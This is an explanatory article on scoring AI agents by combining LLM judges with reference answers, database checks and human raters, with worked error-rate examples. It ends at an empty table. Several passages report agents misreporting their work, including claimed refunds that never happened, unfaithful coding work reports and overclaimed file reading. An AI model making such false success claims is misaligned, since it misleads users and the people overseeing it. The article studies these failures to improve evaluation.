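# Scoring AI Agents with LLM Judges Combined with Reference Answers, Execution Outcomes and Human Raters

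## What a mixed scoring design is and what each grader does in it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools, reading the results, and changing files, bookings or database records. Evaluators give the agent a set of tasks and score each attempt. A second language model often does part of the scoring, because much of an agent's work is free text that ordinary code cannot grade. A mixed design combines such a model with at least one other basis for scoring: a stored answer, a test of the database, a trained classifier, or people.

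Customer service offers a simple case. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card. The database held no record of this. Advani's name for the pattern is false success, and it is common. On τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, 616 of 1,730 failed attempts ended with a claim of this kind. (Advani found them by matching phrases in the closing message, and checked the method by hand on 200 attempts, where it agreed with the human labels 91.5% of the time.)

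Suppose four graders score the airline agent. The first is a language model that reads the request, the tool calls, their results and the closing message. The transcript shows the failure, since the refund call either returned an error or was never made, but it also includes a fluent assurance that all went well, and Advani found that models doing this job rely on the assurance. The second is a database check, which ignores the conversation and compares the refund records with those a correct attempt would leave. It fails the agent because a row is missing. The third checks only the text of the reply against a stored answer, such as a note that the customer is due $686, and finds a match because the agent named the right sum. The fourth is a human rater, whose verdict depends on what the evaluators provide. A rater who sees only the conversation has little reason to doubt the closing message,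 but one who can also open the database will find within a minute that the refund is missing.

So the graders can split with none of them malfunctioning. They scored different things from different information.

### Terms

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its *transcript* is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, observations and final answer. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends, whatever the agent says about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, draws the same line: the transcript may end with the news that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. (Anthropic's word for a run is "trial", and many papers write "trajectory" or "trace" for the transcript.)

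A *grader* is anything that scores a run, and Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail a valid run that the grader's author did not expect. Models can handle free text and nuance, but they cost more than code, can give different scores for the same run, and need to be checked against human scores. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders.

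An *outcome check* is code that tests the outcome of an agent's run, such as unit tests for a coding agent's patch. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, supplies each scenario with the database that a correct run should leave behind. When the conversation ends, a program writes the expected and actual databases in the same fixed format, hashes each (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and passes the run if the hashes match. How much such a check detects depends on the details of the comparison. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a user wanted an auto-reply switched off, but the agent sent the word "False" as text where the software needed the logical value false. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the stored value as proof. A comparison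 that ignored data types would have wrongly passed the run.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score a run or part of one. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write its verdict as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation and C is whatever material the evaluators supply with it, such as instructions or examples. The notation makes a limit plain. Files, database records and live web pages can affect the verdict only if somebody puts them into x or C. (The survey is mostly about judges that get around this by querying the environment or rerunning code themselves.) It also follows that the name of the judge model says little about what the judge can detect. In Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, the same model serves as two judges, one with the customer's request and the agent's final reply, the other with every step and an instruction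 to check each one. Those are different graders.

A *reference answer* is a stored correct answer, solution or list of required facts that a grader compares with the run. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria. The criteria in Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund task include whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. A *trained scorer* is a model fitted to labelled runs to output a score. Advani built a small one, a logistic regression over words and word pairs. The reward models that developers use in training are of the same kind. A *human rater* is a domain expert or crowd worker who scores runs, usually with a rubric.

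### Why agent evaluations mix graders

The LLM judge comes from chatbot evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and human voters which of two chat answers was better, and found that they agreed more than 80% of the time. On one set of questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 and humans agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% between one human and another. This is a historical finding about chat, where the graders compared two pieces of text and had no database to check either against.

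When scoring agents, each kind of grader has a weakness that the others partly cover. Exact checks reject valid variants of the expected answer. Anthropic reports that the grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, marked 96.12 as wrong because it did not match the expected 96.124991… exactly. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and several other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup. Database checks also miss requirements that concern only what the agent says. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct one in all 507 of its business tasks, and in 30 of them adds a rubric for a property of the reply that a database could not show.

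Judges read the agent's own account of its work, which is often too generous. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested only 100 at a time, so refreshing it did not show them all. In customer service, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, estimate that grading replies alone overstates success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four agents they examined this way. People could sort out most such cases, given the time and access, but human grading is slow and expensive, which is why Zheng and colleagues turned to GPT-4. You and colleagues add that annotators often disagree.

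### Six roles for the second source

Evaluations that combine a judge with a second source, such as a database check or human raters, can differ in what the second source does. It can do six jobs, each used to answer a different question.

| Role of the second source | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Input to the judge | Does the agent's work fit facts that the judge could not establish alone? |
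| Separate score | How did the run do on a quality that the judge does not score? |
| Part of a combined score | Did the run meet the various requirements together? |
| Criterion for testing the judge | How often is the judge wrong, and in which direction? |
| Calibration data | What would the agent's score be without the judge's errors? |
| Power to override | Which verdict stands when two sources disagree? |

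*Input to the judge.* *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents claim to have read files that they never opened. Code records which files' contents reached the agent, so the judge doesn't have to work that out. The judge receives this record with the agent's reply and report, but no transcript, and decides whether the agent overclaimed, admitted the gap or kept quiet about it. The judge model can also write its own input. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve maths problems in a separate call, then showed it those solutions as references when it graded. This cut its failures on a small set of gradings from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, but a misconception of GPT-4's could have entered both the reference and the verdict. Supplying a fact also doesn't guarantee that the judge uses it. Advani gave judges the full task specification and saw no gain over the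 best prompt without it.

In some mixed designs, the judge gives a separate score for qualities that the code doesn't check. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents that work alongside people, uses code to compute its environment assertions and its safety rate for protected actions, and uses GPT-4.1 with fixed rubrics to score other qualities. The second score widens what the evaluation covers, but comparing it with the first can't show that the judge made a mistake, because the two scores can differ when both are right. For example, a run with a correct refund and a curt message should do well on the code's score and badly on the judge's.

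*Part of a combined score.* The original τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), compares the final database with an annotated goal state. Its successor τ²-bench has five possible yes-or-no components, which *SpeechGym* (2026) lists: the database matches, the replies contain the required information, the agent made the required tool calls, the user's device ended in the right state, and certain statements in plain language hold true of the conversation. Each task selects some of these and multiplies them,

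R = r₁ × r₂ × … , with every r equal to 0 or 1,

so that one failure fails the run. Other rules for combining scores exist, and the choice matters. So does the number of tasks on which the judge has anything to do. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench scores 112 retail tasks by the database check together with judged statements, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements to judge. On the other 72 the design is mixed in name only.

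*Criterion for testing the judge.* Here the evaluators treat the second source as correct and count how often the judge disagrees with it. In *HAS-Bench*, two human reviewers independently label each sampled item using the judge's rubric, and a third settles their disagreements. The criterion can also be code. Advani treated the benchmark's own check of the final state as the correct verdict on success, and Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs so that every label was known in advance. One source can be an input while another is the criterion. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge scores subgoals against written grading notes, and a human rater then checks the judge. Agreement in that study was very high, but the same model might do much worse without the notes.

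*Calibration data* can come from the same labelled runs as the criterion, but it is used to correct the agent's score. A team that learns its judge passes one in ten failed runs can report that error rate beside the agent's score or use it to compute a corrected score. From here on, calibration means only the second, and the runs scored by both the judge and humans are the *calibration sample*. Anthropic instead uses the word for bringing a judge's grades into line with those of experts, and Mohammadi measures calibration as how closely a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

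*Power to override.* In *CRM-Agent-Bench* the judge scores only the content of the agent's replies, and it cannot pass a run that failed a code check. One run charged a customer twice for a $15.50 checkout. The reply was fine and the required actions had taken place in the right order. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155, and the run failed. The code checks cannot override the judge to pass a run either, so a run with a correct database still fails if the judge rejects the reply. A human reviewer with authority over final scores may be able to change a fail to a pass as well as a pass to a fail.

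### Counting a judge's errors

Once there is a criterion, every run falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from Mohammadi's test, a simulated refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 runs into which he had inserted one fault each. The judge had only the request and the final reply. (The counts follow from the rates he reports, and "pass" for the criterion means that the run contains no fault.)

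| | Criterion: pass | Criterion: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 67 correct passes | 116 false passes |
| **Judge: fail** | 33 false fails | 184 correct fails |

A *false pass* is a run that the judge passes but the criterion fails, and a *false fail* is the reverse. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes: 67 of 100, or 0.67. *Specificity* is the share of truly failed runs that the judge fails: 184 of 300, or 0.61. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that are correct: 67 of 183, or 0.37. The original papers may define these terms differently. Mohammadi, like many people who study fault detection, counts a detected fault as the positive result, so what he calls sensitivity is called specificity here.

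Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on the share of runs that are faulty. In Mohammadi, three quarters of the runs are faulty. If only 5% were, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a seemingly excellent precision of 0.97, but only about 9% of the runs it failed would be faulty.

Plain agreement has a related problem. The judge and the criterion agree on 251 of the 400 runs, or 63%, but two graders who handed out passes and fails at random, at the rates seen in the table, would agree on 52%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

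κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. For the table, kappa is (0.63 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the kappa between judge and human ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

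Three more terms concern what a score means. *Reliability* is how consistently a grader gives the same score when the measurement is repeated. The hash comparison in *EVA-Bench* is perfectly reliable because the same final database always produces the same verdict. A check that confused the text "False" with the value false would be equally reliable, even though it would be wrong every time. The *construct* is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as task success or compliance with a policy. These two are different constructs, since an agent that refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible has completed the task but broken the policy. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct for a stated use.

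*Supervision of the judge* means using information from human raters or execution outcomes to find the judge's errors, and being able to change its scores, its instructions or the reported result in response. If people label a hundred runs but their findings couldn't change any of these, they are only measuring the judge.

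## Deciding what code, references and the judge each score

To build a mixed score, evaluators list what success on a task requires, assign each requirement to a grader that can observe it, and then choose how to combine the results. A team that starts instead with a formula for averaging a judge's score and a database check may find that both graders score the same requirement, or that neither scores one of the others.

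### Assigning each quality to a grader

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel one of two bookings. The fare allows a $214 refund, which takes seven days to arrive. Company policy requires the agent to look up the fare rules and get the customer's agreement before cancelling. Success then has at least six parts.

| Quality | Where the evidence is | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| One cancelled booking, a $214 refund and no other change | Final database | Outcome check |
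| The agent looked up the fare rules before cancelling | Order of the tool calls | Code that reads the log |
| The customer agreed before the agent cancelled | Messages before the cancellation | Judge, on messages that code selects |
| The reply gives the amount and the arrival time | Final reply | Judge with a list of required facts |
| The reply claims nothing that did not happen | Final reply and final database | Judge with the outcome check's result |
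| The explanation is clear and polite | Conversation | Judge with a rubric |

The third row splits one quality between code and a judge. Code finds the cancellation call and cuts the conversation off just before it. The judge then decides whether a reply like "fine, I suppose, go ahead" counts as agreement, which code can't do. If the judge also had to work out which messages came before the call, it could make a mistake that code would not.

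The judge's rubric should leave out any quality that code has already settled. If the rubric also covers whether the agent completed the refund, the refund is counted twice, the second time by a judge that may simply believe the agent's closing message, as Advani's judges did.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* takes the opposite approach and has the judge score everything. Its grading notes are short statements such as "Agent should enable Wifi", one per subgoal, and they cover tool calls and their order as well as replies. The judge checks each note against the transcript, with no access to the environment. The same method therefore works for airline bookings, phone settings and reminders, without new checking code for each. But the judge cannot verify the outcome, because if a tool reports success without changing anything, the transcript looks the same as if the change had been made.

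### Three ways to combine the scores

Let c be the result of the code checks on a run and j the judge's score, both between 0 and 1.

The strictest rule requires all graders to pass, so a run succeeds only if c = 1 and j reaches a set threshold. τ²-bench applies this rule by multiplying its components. The rule suits requirements that can't make up for one another. For example, a polite message doesn't make up for a missing refund. However, false fails accumulate. If five graders each wrongly fail 5% of good runs, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good runs fail.

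A weighted sum gives partial credit:

S = w·c + (1 − w)·j

where w is the weight on code. This can be useful during development, when a team wants to see small improvements, but it lets a good score on one quality pay for a bad score on another.

Under the third rule, code acts as a gate, and the judge's score counts only if the run gets through:

S = c·j, with c equal to 0 or 1.

A gate preserves the judge's finer distinctions among runs that passed and saves the cost of judging those that failed. The failed runs must still count as zeros in the average. Otherwise, each agent's average comes from a different set of tasks, and an agent that passes only the easy ones may look better than it is.

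The choice of what code, references and the judge each score can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent X passes the state checks on 60% of tasks and has a mean judge score of 0.5, while agent Y passes on 40% and has a mean judge score of 0.9.

| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Weight of 0.8 on code | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gate | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

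With equal weights, Y ranks first although it completes fewer tasks. If w is the weight on the state checks, which code scores, X's total is 0.5 + 0.1w and Y's is 0.9 − 0.5w, so X leads only when w is more than two thirds. The threshold is this high because the agents differ by 0.4 on the judge's score and by only 0.2 on the state checks. A component's influence on the ranking depends on how much the agents differ on it as well as on its nominal weight.

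Under the gate, the averages aren't enough to rank the two agents. Y's gated score depends on which runs the judge scored highly. If the judge gave full marks to every run that failed the state check, those runs contribute 0.6 of Y's 0.9 average, and the gate leaves only 0.3. If the judge gave full marks to every run that passed, Y keeps 0.4. X's range of possible scores is wider, so either agent could score higher, and ranking them requires the scores of individual runs.

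Evaluators should therefore publish the component scores, preferably run by run. A reader who has only 0.55 and 0.65 can't tell that Y completes fewer tasks, or apply other weights. Evaluators should also justify the weights they choose. Equal weights imply that raising the judge's average by 0.1 is worth as much as getting the outcome right on another 10% of tasks. I doubt many people would defend that for an airline's refunds.

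It also helps to test whether the ranking changes much under other plausible weights. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ranked six judges on four equally weighted measures, then varied the weights. Under the alternatives it tried, the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.83.

### A weighted sum in practice

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates phone assistants on 192 tasks in an Android emulator. In 86 of these the request is vague, such as "order me lunch", and the agent must work out what the user wants from a log of past activity or by asking a simulated user. Code checks facts such as who a message was sent to and whether an order was created or an alarm set. A judge scores the rest with a rubric written for the task. In one task a student short of money wants the agent to ask his mother for some. The judge receives the text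 message and a description of how the student writes, and the rubric calls for slang, playful emoji and no formality.

(The same rubric forbids a voice or video call. By the reasoning above, that item belongs to code, which could find a call in the action log.)

The score for task i is

Sᵢ = λᵢ·S_rule + (1 − λᵢ)·S_llm

where S_rule is the score from the deterministic checks, S_llm is the judge's, and λᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 1 when code can settle the whole task and 0 when only the judge can score it. On the personalised tasks that use both, the deterministic checks supply a base score and the judge's score is added to it.

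The description of these intermediate weights contradicts the formula. Chen and colleagues make λᵢ proportional to the share of a task's requirements that depend on the user's preferences, and say that tasks with more such requirements give the judge more weight. But λᵢ multiplies the rule score, so raising it gives the judge less weight. Presumably they intended the judge's score to count more on tasks that depend more on the user's preferences. Anyone reusing the design should check whether the software follows the formula or the description, because the two could rank agents differently.

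The benchmark then counts a task as a success only if Sᵢ is above 0.99. With equal weights and a perfect score from code, a run needs more than 0.98 from the judge. In effect all graders must pass, and the weights hardly matter. The weights still affect the average score, which can differ a lot from the success rate. On the easier personalised tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 0.78, but Claude succeeded on 44.2% and Gemini on 34.9%. On the harder ones, Gemini averaged 0.75 but succeeded on only 20.9%. Some of the gap between average score and success rate is real partial success, such as clearing the right clothes out of the wrong shop's basket. Some may come from a judge that rarely gives full marks, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributes.

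Chen and colleagues compared the hybrid score with the average ratings of four human experts on 26 runs. The hybrid score was closer to those ratings than a score from the rules alone. This is a reason to include a judge, but it is little evidence for the weights they chose, since they did not test other weights and 26 runs would probably be too few to compare them.

### Comparing a run with a reference

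Many qualities in the customer-service table need a stored answer of some kind, and a grader can use one in several ways.

Exact match, the simplest method, works for identifiers, dates, yes-or-no answers and numbers with a stated tolerance, as long as the agent gives its answer in a fixed form. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a security benchmark on which models with loosened instructions still identified the right incident, victim and mechanism but left out fields that the scorer needed. Whether such a run should fail depends on what the test is meant to measure. A missing field is a real failure if another program has to read the output, but probably not if a person will read it.

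Text-overlap metrics allow for different wording by counting shared words or phrases. The best known are BLEU, from research on machine translation, and ROUGE, from research on summarisation. They are poorly suited to agents' replies. Suppose the reference is "The refund of $686 was issued to your card", and a reply's score is the harmonic mean of the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply and the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference. "The refund of $686 was not issued to your card" scores 0.95, while "You'll get $686 back on your Visa within a week" scores 0.21. The false reply scores much higher because the metric treats "not" as one extra word among ten.

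A judge with a reference answer can handle both sentences. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score data-analysis agents. Its 68 long tasks, built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science site, contain 2,225 requests. Each request comes with a reference answer and the code that produced it. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether the agent's answer is consistent with the reference in meaning and in numbers, whatever its format, and allows a small tolerance where the agent had to train a model.

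In a blind audit, human and judge agreed on 93.11% of answers, with a kappa of 0.86. Together the two figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%, so the audited answers were split roughly evenly between passes and fails and the high agreement doesn't come from a lopsided sample. The remaining 7% could still matter. The best agent averaged 48.45% and the next 43.50%, a gap smaller than the disagreement rate. If the judge's errors fell equally on all agents the order would stand, but if one agent's style attracted more false passes it might not. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five agents, and it came last, so any favouritism towards its own answers was not enough to lift it.)

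For a task with no single right answer, evaluators can instead give the judge a list of required facts or a rubric. This is now a common way to evaluate models, as Peng, Qi and colleagues note in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). The grading notes in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* are such a list, and the agent's progress is the share of notes that the judge marks as achieved:

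progress = notes achieved / notes in total.

If the cancellation task had four notes and the agent met three, its progress would be 0.75, whether it missed the refund or the arrival time. The formula is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the earlier question about weights applies here too. The framework can also require the agent to meet every note to pass.

The judge scores each note several times, and the majority verdict is used to make the result more stable. A note that splits the verdicts three to two is worth rereading, since its wording may be ambiguous. One of the headline measures, the best progress an agent made in k attempts, needs more care. It is a fair description of an agent's potential, but if the judge occasionally passes a note it should have failed, choosing the best attempt favors attempts with those errors, and the chance of including one grows with k.

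### What a reference does to a judge

Verma and colleagues tested the effect of a reference by having the same judges score the same work with and without one. Their benchmark has 3,808 synthetic business requests, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five tool calls. They rewrote every request at three levels of difficulty, making the wording vaguer at each level but keeping the same reference. Five models then wrote plans, which were not executed.

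Code scores each plan on four measures: whether it picks the right tools, uses the right argument names, follows the reference order and covers all the expected tools. Six judges score the same four measures as 0, 0.5 or 1. On each measure the alignment between judge and code is

alignment = 1 − |p − ℓ|

where p is the score from code and ℓ the judge's. The final figure is the average over measures and plans.

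Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without a reference, all six judges score between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. These figures measure average closeness to the code's score rather than accuracy, so a judge that gives 1 where code gives 0.67 still gets 67%. They are also averaged over plans written by different models. Individual results range from 69% to 85%, depending mostly on which model wrote the plan. For any one model's plans, the six judges are within about four points of each other.

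A grader that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the average score that code gave the plans, which Verma and colleagues report for each model. On the hard plans by Llama-3.3-70B, that grader would get about 84.5%. The six judges got between 83.3% and 84.6%, so they added almost nothing on those plans. Averaged over all five models, full marks would get about 75%, against 78% to 80% for the judges. Part of the cause was that judges without a reference were prompted to start from a score of 1. Starting from 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points on the plans of the two weakest models, and by a point or less on the others.

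Showing the judge the reference helped some models. QwQ-32B rose from about 78% to 83% on hard requests. But across all difficulty levels, the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5.4 did worse on the easier requests but gained about a point on the hard ones.

Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges do worse with the right answer because they anchor on it and penalise plans that order the steps differently. I don't find this convincing, because the code they measure against penalises the same plans, so anchoring should have raised alignment. Their worked cases show the opposite error. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature, but the plan leaves out the shelf-life call. With the reference, Gemini gave the sequence full marks and called it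 logical. Without the reference, it gave 0.5, though for a different fault.

They also ran a control in which they swapped the correct reference for one from another request. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either reference. QwQ-32B's results with the wrong reference matched its results with none, which suggests that it detected the mismatch and ignored the reference. If Gemini had compared the plan with the wrong reference, it would have failed nearly everything and its alignment would have dropped sharply. Instead, merely having a reference seems to have changed how Gemini graded. I would treat this as tentative and worth following up, because some of the control's figures for the correct reference differ from the main results for what seems to be the same set-up.

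The format of the instructions also mattered, though less consistently. A prompt with separate criteria for each measure beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points when Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's plans with a reference. In a second pairing of judge and model, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard requests. The criteria were the same for every request, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rubric written for a particular task would help.

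### How references fail

A reference answer can be wrong from the start. Xu and colleagues had reviewers rerun the code behind every answer, then had a coding agent, Codex, answer the same requests so that people could inspect each mismatch. Some mismatches came from errors in the reference code or from ambiguous wording. The team fixed the tasks it could and dropped the rest, which reduced 77 draft tasks to 68. Without these checks, agents lose points for the benchmark's mistakes, and better agents probably lose more, because they are more likely to reach the right answer where the reference is wrong.

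A correct reference can also go out of date. Prices, office-holders and document versions change after someone writes the reference, so an agent that looks up the current value is marked wrong. Evaluators can specify a date in the question, freeze the data that the agent sees, or store a query that recomputes the answer.

When several solutions are valid, scoring against a single reference penalizes legitimate alternatives. One request in *AgentJudgeBench* asks how unusual a $184.73 purchase is for a particular customer. The reference checks the timing, then the amount, then combines the results. Llama-3.3-70B checked the amount first. The order of these two checks doesn't matter because they are independent, but the code, which compares the sequences position by position, gave 0.33. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave full marks. This disagreement lowers the judge's alignment, although the judge was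 arguably right.

A small human check suggests that such cases affect which judge looks best. Annotators checked 120 hard requests, one annotator per request, and often accepted extra arguments that the tool allowed but the reference lacked. QwQ-32B's alignment was 82.9% with the code scores and 74.3% with the annotators' corrected scores, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 82.2% to 79.4%. Switching from the code scores to the annotators' scores changed the ranking of the judges a good deal, whereas adjusting the weights on the four measures had barely affected it.

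Long tasks complicate scoring further because an early mistake can make later answers wrong. Each reference answer in *LongDS-Bench* assumes that all the earlier steps were correct, so an agent that applies the wrong filter on turn 5 may handle turn 20 perfectly and still fail it. Xu and colleagues call this a cascade error. They attribute between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the agent, to the length of the tasks, and cascade errors were the largest category of these. The score for a late turn therefore measures all the work up to that point, which is reasonable to measure but isn't the same as skill at that turn's request.

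A reference in the judge's prompt can't also be used to test the judge, because a verdict that agrees with the reference shows only that the judge followed it. In the *AgentJudgeBench* condition where the judge sees the reference, code computes its scores from that same reference, so high alignment means that the judge can reproduce the code's comparison. If the reference is wrong, the judge and the code make the same mistakes and alignment stays high. The annotators also saw the reference and the code's scores, which may have pulled their verdicts in the same direction. Testing the judge requires people, or an outcome check, whose verdict doesn't depend on the reference. To find faults in the reference itself, somebody has to solve some of the tasks without looking at it.

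### Checking the evidence path with code

Flynt would not use a judge at all for agents that answer questions from company records, where an answer can be right for bad reasons. Suppose the question is whether Morgan could have known by March 5 that a client was about to leave, and an agent answers yes after reading a report dated March 12. The answer may be true, but the agent used evidence that Morgan could not have had. Flynt argues that a judge can't reliably catch this unless it also receives the access rules, the dates and the list of places the agent should have searched. Once evaluators have written those down in a form a machine can check, he argues, code can do the scoring.

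*GroundEval* puts this into practice with a contract for each task. Software records a normal run of the agent and drafts the contract from it, and a person corrects the draft. The contract states which evidence is in bounds and what the agent must check, but it doesn't prescribe a route. Code then gives each run an answer score and a trajectory score, the latter for the path through the evidence, and combines them:

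S = (wₐ·answer + wₜ·trajectory) × (1 − v)²

where the two weights add up to 1 and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or date rules. This is a weighted sum inside a soft gate. If half the calls break a rule, the agent keeps a quarter of its score.

In the main example, the agent had to say whether anyone created a certain page in the company's wiki on a given day. It said no without ever opening the page, which did exist. Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the response 0.9 and 0.85, while its answer score was 0.000 and its combined score 0.191. The comparison is not quite fair, since the judges saw only the question and the response, without the record of searches or the correct answer. Comparing the response with a stored answer of "yes" would have been enough to fail this run. The other two worked examples also end in wrong answers, so none of the three shows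 a correct answer from forbidden evidence, the case on which Flynt's argument depends. He also doesn't test a judge that has the contract and the full record in its prompt.

I think the argument is stronger than the demonstration. Code can check records to see whether an agent opened a file and whether the file existed on a given date, and using a language model for this can only add errors. Code also gives the same result every time, which makes it useful for comparing versions of an agent.

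Repeatable scores still depend on what the contract's author counted as correct. *GroundEval* bases what a person could have known on the records their role could open. By that rule, someone who attended a meeting but can't open its transcript counts as not knowing what was said there. An evaluator might reject that definition, and repeatable scoring wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The main limit is the work of writing the checks. Flynt's test bed is a simulated company with nine record systems, 72 people and 22,530 logged events, and its configuration declares 25 kinds of causal link and 19 kinds of expected follow-up. Real companies rarely have records that complete. Drafting contracts from observed runs saves labour, but a draft covers only what the agent did, so the reviewer must notice any search the agent should have made and didn't. Each agent framework also needs its own adapter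 to capture tool calls, and evidence that reaches the agent by another route, such as text already in its prompt, isn't recorded. The method deliberately doesn't score style or persuasiveness. For the airline, this kind of check could score the second row of the table and the ordering half of the third, and the judge would still score the rest.

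## Comparing the judge with execution outcomes

A judge and an outcome check can both score whether the agent completed the task in a given run. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing them is an easy way to test a judge, because the check is already written and takes almost no effort to rerun. The result is easy to misread, though, because outcome checks are sometimes wrong too.

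### Scoring the same runs twice

Evaluators score the same set of runs with the LLM judge and the execution checks, keeping each grader's verdict out of the other's input. They then count how many runs fall into each of the four combinations of pass and fail, and have people review some runs from each.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | Both may have missed the same failure | The judge accepted a false claim, or the check rejected a valid result |
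| **Judge fails** | The judge was too strict, or the check tests too little | Both may have rejected an unusual but valid solution |

Either the judge or the execution check can be wrong. If evaluators use the check as the standard, as Advani did, they count every disagreement as the judge's error. This is reasonable only after people have reviewed a sample of the disagreements and found that the check was nearly always right.

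Suppose the judge and the check both score 1,000 runs. The judge passes 300 that the check fails, the check passes 20 that the judge fails, and they agree on the other 680. Reviewers with time for 100 runs might take all of the 20, plus 50 of the 300 and 30 of the 680. Each of the 50 then represents six of the 300. If the reviewers agree with the check on 40 of the 50, they would estimate that the 300 include 240 false passes by the judge and 60 false fails by the check.

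Reviewers should also check a sample of the runs on which the graders agree, because comparing the graders with each other cannot reveal mistakes they share. Two shared mistakes among the 30 runs reviewed would imply about 45 among the 680. The reviewers should work without seeing either verdict, and they need access to the environment as well as the conversation.

### Expert labels for web agents

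For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label every run instead of a sample. The 1,302 runs come from four models working on 351 web browser tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six researchers who study web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning from the runs, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They judged whether each run had succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress. On a subset of the runs, a second annotator agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

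Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 judges. Some of the rules inspect the website, but others match the agent's answer against a stored string, so not all of them are outcome checks in the sense used here. One judge, GPT-4o, received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its contents.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | False passes per 100 successful runs | False fails per 100 successful runs |
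|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 | 17 |

The last two columns follow from the other two. False fails are 100 × (1 − recall), and false passes are 100 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The two graders made almost the same number of errors, 55 and 53 per 100 successful runs, so a single accuracy figure would hardly separate them. But most of the rules' errors were good runs they failed, while most of the judge's were bad runs it passed. If experts counted 100 successes, the rules would count about 67 and the judge about 119.

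The rules often failed a run over its wording. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and an agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the rule required the park's name alone. How often this happened depended on the benchmark. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, the rules produced no false passes and recognised 91.9% of the successes. On the longer tasks of WorkArena++, which uses the same software, they recognised only 38.5%.

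No judge reached 70% precision, and the judges' errors had a different source. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

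These errors can change which agent looks better. The success rates below are for two of the agents on WebArena, the benchmark of general web tasks. The numbers of runs in brackets are not in the paper, but the percentages are consistent with 78 tasks per agent.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
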